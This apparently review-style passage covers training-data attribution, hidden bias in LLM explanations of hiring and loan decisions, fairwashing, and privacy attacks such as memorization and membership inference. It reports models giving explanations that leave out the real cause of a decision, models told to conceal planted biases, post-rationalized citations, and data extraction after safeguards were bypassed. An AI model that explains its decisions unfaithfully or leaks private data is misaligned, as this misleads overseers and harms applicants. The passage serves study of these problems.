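A correlation of 0.257 means that the EK-FAC scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in rank. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the approximation by working backwards through the training run from the output, reloading each earlier state of the model and calculating how much each document used at that step affected the result. They got a correlation of 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, and removed a random 1% of the data. This kind of test probably favours MAGIC somewhat, because it follows one run with its random choices fixed while the older methods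 estimate an average over many runs, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as researchers remove more data, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset. It also takes three to five times as much computation as the training run for every output it explains, which is practical for fine-tuning. If the employer had fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of its own past decisions, the engineer could find out which had contributed most to this rejection. In a similar use, *Small edits, large models* (2026) ranked 236 training documents by their influence on questions about animal welfare, and in all five training runs the top ten were Wikipedia edits by advocates. On general questions about the same subjects, those edits were no more prominent than chance would predict.

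For pretraining, the same method would require several more pretraining runs for each output explained, and access to saved states that only the developer has. Even checking a method that needs less compute is difficult at that scale, because the check itself requires retraining the model many times. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) reduced the number of retrainings needed by a factor of two to five, by estimating how much of the variation between retrained models comes from random differences in training. But 100 retrainings instead of 300 is still far too many for a developer that can barely afford to train its model once.

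### What influence functions find in pretraining data

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in the pretraining dataset of a model with eight billion weights. Since they couldn't retrain the model, they gave it one more training step on a passage TrackStar had selected, then measured whether the answer became more probable.

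BM25, an old search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. But TrackStar's passages did more to raise the probability of the answer. Many of them didn't contain the fact and seemed to work by reinforcing a name or a type of answer. So a passage that proves an answer correct may not be one that led the model to give it.

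In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions can find the sentences from which a model learned a fact. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, if that half was rare enough. Then they applied influence functions to the facts that only the first model had learned. At best, 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves, and on a second dataset 35% did.

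With one of the methods, about two thirds of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Short texts like this probably ranked high partly because of how the researchers rescaled the scores. Others may have contributed to the output, since training on "Paris" often makes a model more likely to output it, so this share isn't simply an error rate. But an engineer looking at the list would struggle to tell which sentences had mattered.

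### Finding identical text

Text matching is much faster and doesn't estimate causes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data for exact copies of parts of a model's output. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the index is sorted, the program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, so a trillion positions take about 40 comparisons.

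*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a program that splits the output into tokens and, starting at each word, finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data. It then adjusts the ends of each match so that no word is cut in half, and discards any match contained in a longer one. In a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

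Such a match proves that the words were in the training data. This helps in judging whether a model has copied something, a question close to the problem of memorization. It doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without that document, because the same words may appear on hundreds of other pages. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that put it differently, which the search can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this weakness in code. When variables were renamed, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival tool on those longer than 15, because every new name broke the match.

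The tool would be almost useless to the rejected applicant, because the word "reject" appears in a huge number of documents and a full rejection letter would mostly match other rejection letters.

### Influences spread over many documents

The association between career gaps and unreliability probably comes from more than a hundred documents. Suppose a million documents contributed to it, and removing them all from training would lower the probability of "reject" from 0.62 to 0.40. If they contributed equally, each would account for about 0.0000002 of that drop. Random differences between training runs would hide an effect that small, and an estimate as rough as EK-FAC's has little chance of ranking the million documents above the rest.

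Findings by Grosse and colleagues suggest that influence on an output is commonly spread across many training passages. In the outputs they examined, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. Because the search covered millions of passages, that 1% still amounts to tens of thousands.

Documents can also substitute for one another, as the summary line and the job dates did in the CV. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training documents. A behaviour appears if the model was trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any one group changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour.

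The Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of how much real text overlaps. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences from which the model seemed to learn each fact, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model lost 261 facts, but it gained others and could still infer many answers from the remaining text.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but 45% when 50 documents stated each fact in different ways. TRAK, another popular attribution method, fell from about 90% to under 10%.

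Part of the cause is the usual loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the gradient for that token contains a factor of 1 − *p*. Once the model has learned a fact so well that *p* = 0.99, this factor cuts the weight of the token that states the fact to a hundredth, and irrelevant tokens in the document outweigh it. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. For a separate set of real facts, they deleted the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 46% with the corrected scores, compared with 30% with the original ones.

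This is progress, but 50 documents that state one fact are much easier to trace than the sources of a stereotype. Some texts may call career gaps a red flag, others may only describe successful people whose careers had none, and their effect may depend on the combination. Text matching fails here too, because these texts share no particular wording. A search for "career gap" would also return articles that defend people who have one.

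Testing a whole category of text would be more realistic. A developer could train two smaller models, one with recruitment advice and one without, and compare how they treat employment gaps. This could show that the category matters without scoring individual pages. But the developer would first need to think of the right category, and removing the advice might change nothing if other texts contain the same association.

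### Citations to retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents before answering and include the results in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then cites the documents in its answer. Tracing the source seems easy in this case, since the reader can open the cited documents.

A cited document can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from its training, and then cites a document containing the same answer. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it would be faithful only if the answer depended on the document. The paper calls this kind of unfaithful citation post-rationalization.

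Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this line of research with an added control. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. If unfaithful citations occurred independently, an answer with five citations would probably include at least one. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful than the model they started from, and one was slightly less faithful.

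The rate may not carry over to other uses. Models learn much of Wikipedia's content during training, so they have less need for the retrieved page. They can't have learned an employer's private hiring policy that way. Even so, if the screening model rejects the applicant and cites a clause about unexplained gaps, the engineer shouldn't assume that the clause affected the decision. They can test this by editing the prompt, as they did with the career gap, and that takes far less computation than retraining the model.

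### What developers disclose

Nearly all methods for tracing an output to training data require the data itself, which most developers of leading models don't publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal. This third edition added indicators on how companies acquire data. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). The fall may be partly because the team made several indicators harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of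 foundation model developers*, 2025).

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026.

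A summary of the training data can help a publisher work out whether a developer might have used its website, but it doesn't help the applicant much because it describes sources and collections rather than individual documents. Nobody can use it to search for a sentence, compute a gradient or retrain a model with one document left out. Publishing the documents would make all three possible, but could expose the people who appear in them.

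Open weights only partly make up for this. With a model such as Llama or Qwen, an outsider could take an article that calls career gaps a red flag and estimate its influence on the verdict. But the calculation works for any text, including text written after the model was trained, so a high score wouldn't show that the article was in the training data.

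## How does bias learned from data escape the explanation, and what does that do to fairness?

Engineers can measure a bias without finding the training documents that caused it. For example, they can change one detail across many CVs and count the model's verdicts to see whether that detail affects them. They can then check whether the model's stated reasons mention the detail.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" for any systematic change in a model's decisions caused by an attribute of the input. Such a bias may be fair or unfair. For example, a model that prefers applicants with forklift licences is biased in this sense, but the preference is probably appropriate for a warehouse job. The researchers call a bias unverbalized if it changes the model's decisions but rarely appears as a reason in its explanations.

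### How bias gets into a model

Some groups write much less of the training text than others, so much of what a model learns about them may come from outsiders, including hostile ones. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, give the example of "Mock Ebonics", parodies of how some African Americans speak.

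Text written without hostile intent can also teach a model a stereotype if it keeps repeating the same association. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote reference letters for people called Kelly and Joseph. It tended to describe Kelly as warm and likable, and Joseph as a leader and role model. Neither letter is insulting, and a reader who saw only Kelly's would have no reason to object.

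Developers filter the training text and train the model on people's preferences, but raters can only penalise what they notice. Hofmann and colleagues argue that most people recognise open racism, but few are aware of prejudice against a dialect. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained on human feedback, by scoring the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5 when the prompt named the group, but barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, when the prompt only quoted someone using African American English.

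Feedback on explanations has the same weakness. A rater who reads one rejection at a time can object to an offensive reason, but can't see that the model rejects women more often.

### Proxies

A model can respond to an applicant's sex or race even when the CV states neither. A first name, a dialect, a college or membership of a women's rugby club can indicate these traits, and researchers call such details proxies. A career gap can also be a proxy, because women take time off to raise children more often than men do.

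In the hypothetical case, the probability of "reject" was 0.62 with the career gap and 0.21 without it. Suppose those figures hold for every applicant, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap. The model will then reject about 37% of the women and 25% of the men, even if it computes nothing about anyone's sex. "The career gap counted against you" would be a faithful explanation for the applicants it affected, with no mention of sex.

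The model might instead infer from the gap that the applicant is a mother and mark her down for that. The same sentence would then leave out the most important part of the reason. The applicant can't tell which of these happened, and deleting names from the CVs wouldn't prevent either.

Omissions like this are hard to spot because almost every CV has a real weakness, such as the missing budget experience, that a model can cite instead.

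### What a model associates with a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the dialect study, is the best-known demonstration that a model's statements about a group can be a poor guide to how it treats members of that group. The researchers adapted a linguistics method in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put tweets in African American English or Standardized American English into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that language models gave to different adjectives. One set paired each of 2,019 tweets with a translation into the other dialect, so that only the dialect differed.

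The researchers tested 12 versions of five models. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers didn't ask the models whether they were prejudiced, but anyone who asked GPT-4 for its view of African Americans would have received a favorable answer that didn't reveal its negative associations with the dialect.

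The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of this covert prejudice. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing didn't fully explain the results.

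These models are old now, and no court would convict someone on the basis of a tweet. The researchers also didn't ask the models to explain their verdicts, so the study doesn't measure whether such explanations are faithful. But it does show that employers can't rely on the easiest check, which is to ask the model what it thinks of a group.

### Hiring bias under realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined the reasons models gave. They gave models real CVs for IT jobs, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple version of the test, like those in earlier research, the instructions worked and the candidates did about equally well.

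The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The rates at which models recommended an interview then differed by up to 12 percentage points. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the measurable gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10%.

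All these biases favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity-related passages from Meta's description made little difference.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex as a factor in the models' reasoning. The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its verdict on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent group, but its reasoning contained no acknowledgement of this. Some of those changes may have been random, but random changes would favour each group about equally often, so they can't explain the overall gap.

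In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same CV. Its explanation for either decision would satisfy a recruiter who hadn't read the other. In both, the model listed long experience and an engineering degree as strengths, and a government background and an unpolished format as weaknesses. But it described Williams's skills as transferable, while it said the same weaknesses might keep Baker out of the top tier.

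### Removing the information inside the model

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations. They collected activations from a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged them for each group. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction **u** that tracks the group. They then moved every activation **v** to the midpoint *m* between the two groups along that direction:

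**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*) **u**

For instance, if activations for the two groups average 1 and 3 along **u**, then *m* is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, while their components at right angles to **u** stay the same. The researchers did this at every layer and token, for both race and sex.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method also worked when the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The researchers largely removed this preference using a direction they had derived from explicit racial cues in unrelated text, which is good evidence that the preference was at least partly about race and not just about something else, such as the colleges' prestige.

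On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this rise seems too large for that explanation. Closing a 12-point race gap by raising only the lower group would add 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large sex gap the same way would add another 6, for a total of 12 points compared with the actual rise of 13.5.

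The intervention needs access to the model's weights, so an employer that rents its model can't use it. It removes one influence that the explanations left out, but it doesn't make the explanations more faithful, and somebody has to know which influence to remove.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for candidates. Their program needs only the ability to run the model:

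1. It sorts the inputs into 10 groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads those 30 texts, without seeing any verdicts, and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, a language model writes instructions for adding it to an input, removing it and recognising it in a stated reason. Another model discards factors whose edits would change too much else.
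3. The program runs the model under test on the original inputs and drops any factor that it cites in more than 30% of its responses.
4. It runs the model on pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, in growing batches. It drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the verdict changed.
5. It reports the remaining factors whose effect is statistically significant.

The test of significance, McNemar's test, ignores pairs where the verdict stayed the same. Let *n*₊ be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the version with the factor, and *n*₋ the number where it accepts only the version without. If the factor has no effect, the two should be about equal. The test statistic is

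(*n*₊ − *n*₋)² / (*n*₊ + *n*₋)

Suppose that among 2,500 loan applications, 150 succeed only with the factor and 75 only without it. The success rates differ by 3 percentage points, and the test statistic is (150 − 75)² / (150 + 75) = 25. A value that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. Testing many factors makes false positives more likely, so the program divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the threshold would be 0.001.

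The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In the hiring task, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 points. They also found biases that earlier manual studies hadn't covered, such as the first three in this table:

| Task | Factor | Model | Rise in acceptance |
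|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Spanish ability | QwQ-32B | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |

The job description didn't ask for Spanish. In one of the religion pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and an acceptable risk in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

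To check the program, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases. The program detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly left out all 40 that the model was told to state. In five repeated runs on the loan task with another model, the program found a sex bias every time and the English bias four times.

A factor can count as unverbalized even if the model cites it in a quarter of the relevant cases. For a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so their sizes are uncertain. The program also can't find a factor that no person or model has proposed. And a short list of unverbalized biases doesn't mean that a model is fair. Grok 4.1 Fast had few, partly because it often discussed race openly. For one racial factor, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

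Across the three tasks, all the significant sex biases favoured women and all the significant racial biases favoured minorities, the opposite of what the dialect study found. One possible reason is that names signal a group openly, and developers have trained models hard against open prejudice, perhaps enough to overcorrect. That training may not have covered dialect. This is only a guess, because none of these studies tested names and dialect on the same recent models.

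### Are explanations worse at reporting sex and race?

The hiring studies might suggest that models are especially likely to leave out sensitive factors. Mayne and colleagues found little sign of this. They examined the explanations that misled all five of the observers trying to predict a model's answers. For each feature of a case, they calculated the relative risk:

RR = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

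The relative risk is the rate at which explanations mislead in pairs where an attribute changes, divided by the rate in pairs where it doesn't. If those rates were 10% and 7% for education, for example, the relative risk would be about 1.4. When models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, the relative risk was about 1.0 for sex, race and age. It was higher for education, although Mayne and colleagues give both 1.4 and 1.60. When models predicted whether breast cancer would recur, radiation therapy had the highest relative risk, at 1.83. The researchers conclude that most of the failures come from the difficulty of describing how relevant factors combine, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

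Sex did matter in the pedestrian dilemma. GPT-5.2 dropped its stated principle when the men and women swapped places, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar misleading explanation. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6.0% of the observers' errors, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

The income test disagrees with the hiring studies less than it seems to. Every pair in the test differed in one or two features, so when sex stayed the same, something else had changed, such as education or occupation. A relative risk of 1.0 therefore means that pairs differing in sex produced misleading explanations about as often as pairs differing only in other features. It does not mean that the models always reported the influence of sex.

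The tasks also differ. The income data come from the 1994 US census, and a model's explanation can openly mention that men earned more than women that year. In hiring, an explanation can't acceptably give a candidate's sex as the reason for preferring her, and training discourages models from giving that reason. The moral dilemmas are closer to hiring in this respect, since the model has to choose between people.

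Education may well cause more misleading explanations overall, but explanations of hiring decisions still leave out sex and race. An employer worried about discrimination should give more weight to the hiring studies, because they test the kind of decision it makes.

### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

The omissions described so far are unintentional, but a company could also produce them deliberately. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced its title as a term for creating a false impression that a model is fair. The paper considers a common kind of explanation in which a simple set of rules imitates a complicated model. Many sets of rules imitate a model almost equally well, so a dishonest company can pick one that treats the groups more equally than the model does.

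Suppose a model advances 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A set of rules that rejects 25 of those men and advances 25 more women, but otherwise matches the model, would agree with it on 950 of 1,000 applicants. An auditor might accept the rules as a 95% accurate explanation, even though their gap is only 10 points.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, showed on real data that explanations can make unfair models look fairer than they are. Their explanations were less than half as unfair as the models, yet matched more than 92% of the models' decisions on income, 96% on marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit. The explanations remained about as accurate for people outside the group they were built for, and for other models, so checking accuracy on new cases wouldn't expose them.

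Feature attribution is vulnerable too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments by Slack and colleagues in which SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, consistently made discriminating models look fair. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, many of them unrealistic, and a model can give unbiased outputs on those inputs while discriminating against real people.

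A company may be able to hide bias with a true explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected customer that belonging to that group would have secured the loan, or that doubling their income would have. If both are true, the bank can choose to give only the second explanation.

These experiments and examples don't involve large language models, where fairwashing might be even easier. Arcuschin and colleagues planted concealed biases using only an instruction in the prompt. A model can also produce an innocent explanation for a biased decision without anyone asking for one, as the Williams and Baker pair shows.

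### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation made in good faith can also be more accurate for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that imitate models that predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The match between explanation and model differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups.

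They also proved that an explanation misstates the gap between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors for each group. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the rules overstate women's rate of advancement by 5 points and understate men's by 5, so they hide 10 points of the gap. Errors that cancel out within each group would leave the gap unchanged.

For language models, the evidence is weaker. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to five small models, including BERT and GPT-2. One of their measures was how far the probability of the model's answer falls when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. The quality of explanations differed significantly between male and female sentences in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of model, method, measure, dataset and training run. In 54.8% of the combinations,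 the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

Differences were still common when the researchers trained models only on perfectly balanced pairs of sentences, so biased data can't be the whole cause. However, the models' task was to identify gender, which makes gendered words unusually important. The direction of the differences also varied, so the study doesn't show that attribution consistently serves one sex worse.

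In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) examined written explanations from five recent models. Each prompt stated a decision about a person and asked the model to justify it. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the person's demographic details, and the explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average. But the main significance test checked only whether the differences were above zero, not which group got the longer explanation, so any two texts with slightly different wording would pass. A better comparison would use two names from the same group to measure how much explanations vary when the group stays the same.

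### What many cases show that one explanation can't

Here are three invented models, each of which has rejected the same woman and told her that she has no budget experience:

| Model | Men rejected | Women rejected | Rise in rejections when a man's name becomes a woman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 4 points |
| C | 25% | 37% | 0 points |

Model A shows no sign of bias in either test. Model B penalises women's names, but the women who applied were better qualified on average, so the overall rejection rates came out equal and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Model C penalises career gaps, as in the earlier calculation, so changing the name has no effect and would not reveal the problem either. Reading the woman's explanation would not reveal the problem with B or C.

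Changing the name on only her CV wouldn't settle the matter either. The verdict might change by chance, and even a reliable change might not be typical. The employer needs to test many CVs, but fewer than it would need to compare separate groups of men and women, because each CV is compared with itself. If 8% of verdicts change when the name does, about 200 CVs, each tested under both names, are enough to put a 4-point difference in rejection rates two standard errors from zero. Detecting the same difference between separate groups, with about 30% of each rejected, would take roughly 1,050 men and 1,050 women. With 300 applications, the employer can run the name test but can't reliably detect a 4-point gap between men's and women's rejection rates.

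Neither test can show whether model C is unfair. The employer may be able to justify counting the gap if recent experience matters for running a warehouse, but not if the model is penalising parents. A faithful explanation would identify the gap as the cause, so the employer would know what it had to justify. To find the difference in rejection rates, the employer would also need to know each applicant's sex, which many CVs don't state.

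## What private information can an explanation reveal?

Suppose the applicant's CV says the eighteen-month gap was for cancer treatment. The model writes a chain of thought that mentions the treatment, then answers "reject". If the employer's software shows the chain of thought next to the answer, a manager who never opens the CV learns about the illness.

The applicant and the referee whose phone number is on the CV are third parties here, because somebody else gave the model a document containing their information. Users are also at risk, for example when an assistant with access to their medical records books a restaurant for them. The people whose text the developer used for training are at risk too, and they may never have heard of the employer. Information in the prompt is the easiest to expose because the model can copy it word for word, whereas information from the training data can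 be recovered only if the weights have retained it.

Explanations add to these risks because they contain more information than the answer. A verdict of "advance" or "reject" carries at most one bit. Scoring how much each phrase in a 200-phrase CV contributed to that verdict produces 200 numbers, and a chain of thought can run to hundreds of words. A tool that translates activations into text could even reveal something the model has inferred about a person that isn't in the prompt, such as that they are a parent.

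### Memorization

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each next token in its training texts. Sometimes the probability rises enough that the model can reproduce a passage, which researchers call memorization. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized. Of these, 604 contained text from the training data, including some people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Some passages appeared in only one training document, though that document usually repeated them several times.

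*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that a model reproduces more of a text if the text appeared more often in the training data, if the model is larger, and if the prompt quotes a longer stretch of the original. The effect of repetition fits the experiment by Speck and Shepard, in which a passage that appeared once, early in GPT-2's training, left no detectable trace by the end.

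Developers train chatbots not to recite their training data, but this only partly works. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT depart from its usual conversational style. With it, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text for about $200, some with personal contact details. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, and 4% from GPT-4.1. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are common online, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily a model would reproduce a CV that somebody posted once.

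### Membership inference from attribution scores

Someone who can't get a model to reproduce a record may still be able to work out that the record was in its training data. This is called membership inference, and it can be as harmful as seeing the record. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train it also learns that the patient has the disease. If the employer had fine-tuned its model on past applications, an applicant's current boss could use membership inference to find out that they had applied elsewhere.

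Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that attribution scores can reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to make a model more confident about the records it trains on. When a model is confident about a record, small changes to the input barely change its output, so the gradient scores are all close to zero and differ little from one another.

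An invented classifier shows the arithmetic. It multiplies three facts about an applicant by weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability *p* with the standard logistic formula. The gradient score of each fact is then its weight times *p*(1 − *p*). That factor is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and 0.24 when *p* is 0.60. To measure how much the scores vary, Shokri and colleagues add up the squared differences between each score and the average score. An attacker who sets a threshold of 0.01 would reach these conclusions about two applicants:

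| Applicant | *p* | Scores | Variance | Attacker's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.02, −0.01, 0.005 | 0.00045 | In the training data |
| B | 0.60 | 0.48, −0.24, 0.12 | 0.26 | Not in the training data |

The guess about applicant A could be wrong, because A may be an easy case that was not in the classifier's training data. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker flags. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, and flags 300 of the training records and 100 of the others. The true positive rate is 30%, the false positive rate is 10%, and a quarter of the flagged records are not training records. With a stricter threshold, the attacker might flag 100 training records and one other. The true positive rate falls to 10%, but the false positive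 rate falls to 0.1%, and 99% of the flagged records are training records.

This is why recent studies report how many training records an attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, random guessing would find 0.1% of them. Even with a strict threshold, many accusations can be false if few of the people tested were in the training data. If only one in a hundred was, about half of the accusations in the stricter example would be false.

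Shokri and colleagues tried their attack on six datasets. It clearly worked on two, one of shopping histories with 600 yes-or-no features and one of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training records than on new ones. The hospital model was right on about 98% of its training records and 52% of new ones. On two tables with far fewer features, the models had barely overfitted and the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on two sets of photographs, even though those models had overfitted, because gradients differ so much from picture to picture.

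Whether attribution scores help an attacker depends on what else the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the correct answer for a record and can see the model's probabilities can calculate the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that record. Shokri and colleagues found no sign that the scores helped an attacker who already had the loss. But a service might release only a verdict and an explanation, leaving the scores as the only numbers the attacker gets.

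The attack also failed against LIME and SmoothGrad, two methods that run the model on many altered copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues guessed that such methods might be safe because the altered copies may be so unlike real records that the scores reveal little about how the model treats the records it trained on.

### Stronger attacks on image classifiers

Using a single threshold for every record ignores the fact that some records are easy for any model. Huang and colleagues instead compare a record's scores with those from other models, some trained with that record and some without it, and check which group's scores they resemble more.

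Huang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that they had fine-tuned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the older threshold attack found 0.12% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, barely better than chance. Their best attack found 9.3%. A strong attack based on the loss found 5.4%, so the explanation revealed more than the loss did in this test. They call the comparison a brief proof of concept, and they didn't test whether combining the explanation and the loss would reveal more. Results varied widely by dataset and method. The same attack found about 20% of the training images in a set of food photographs but only about 1% in a set of road signs, and with an approximation of SHAP it never found more than 0.6%.

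*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 15 explanation methods with their default settings, again on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the attack found between about 1% and 45% of the training images, depending on the method, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The lowest figure was for Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of a picture, and the highest was for Anchors, which looks for a set of features that is enough to determine the model's answer. The attack found about 10% with LIME and with SmoothGrad, so the earlier guess that such methods were safe looks wrong.

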